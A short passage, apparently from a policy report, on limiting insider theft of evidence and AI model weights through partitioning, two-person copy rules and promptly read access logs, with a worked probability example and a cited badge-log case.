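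Access limits and logging would have to reduce the risk that vetting leaves. If the body divided its evidence into ten equal parts, with 12 vetted assessors for each, the chance of losing something would still be 25 per cent, but the chance of losing any particular part would be 3 per cent. Model weights need stricter limits, because part of the staff may be enough to lose all of them. If copying them took two people acting together, a lone betrayer could not do it, and the chance of having two or more betrayers among the 120 would be about 3 per cent. Logs would help only if someone read them promptly and if they recorded what each person opened and copied, since Google's record of Ding's identity card apparently showed him at work while he was in China.
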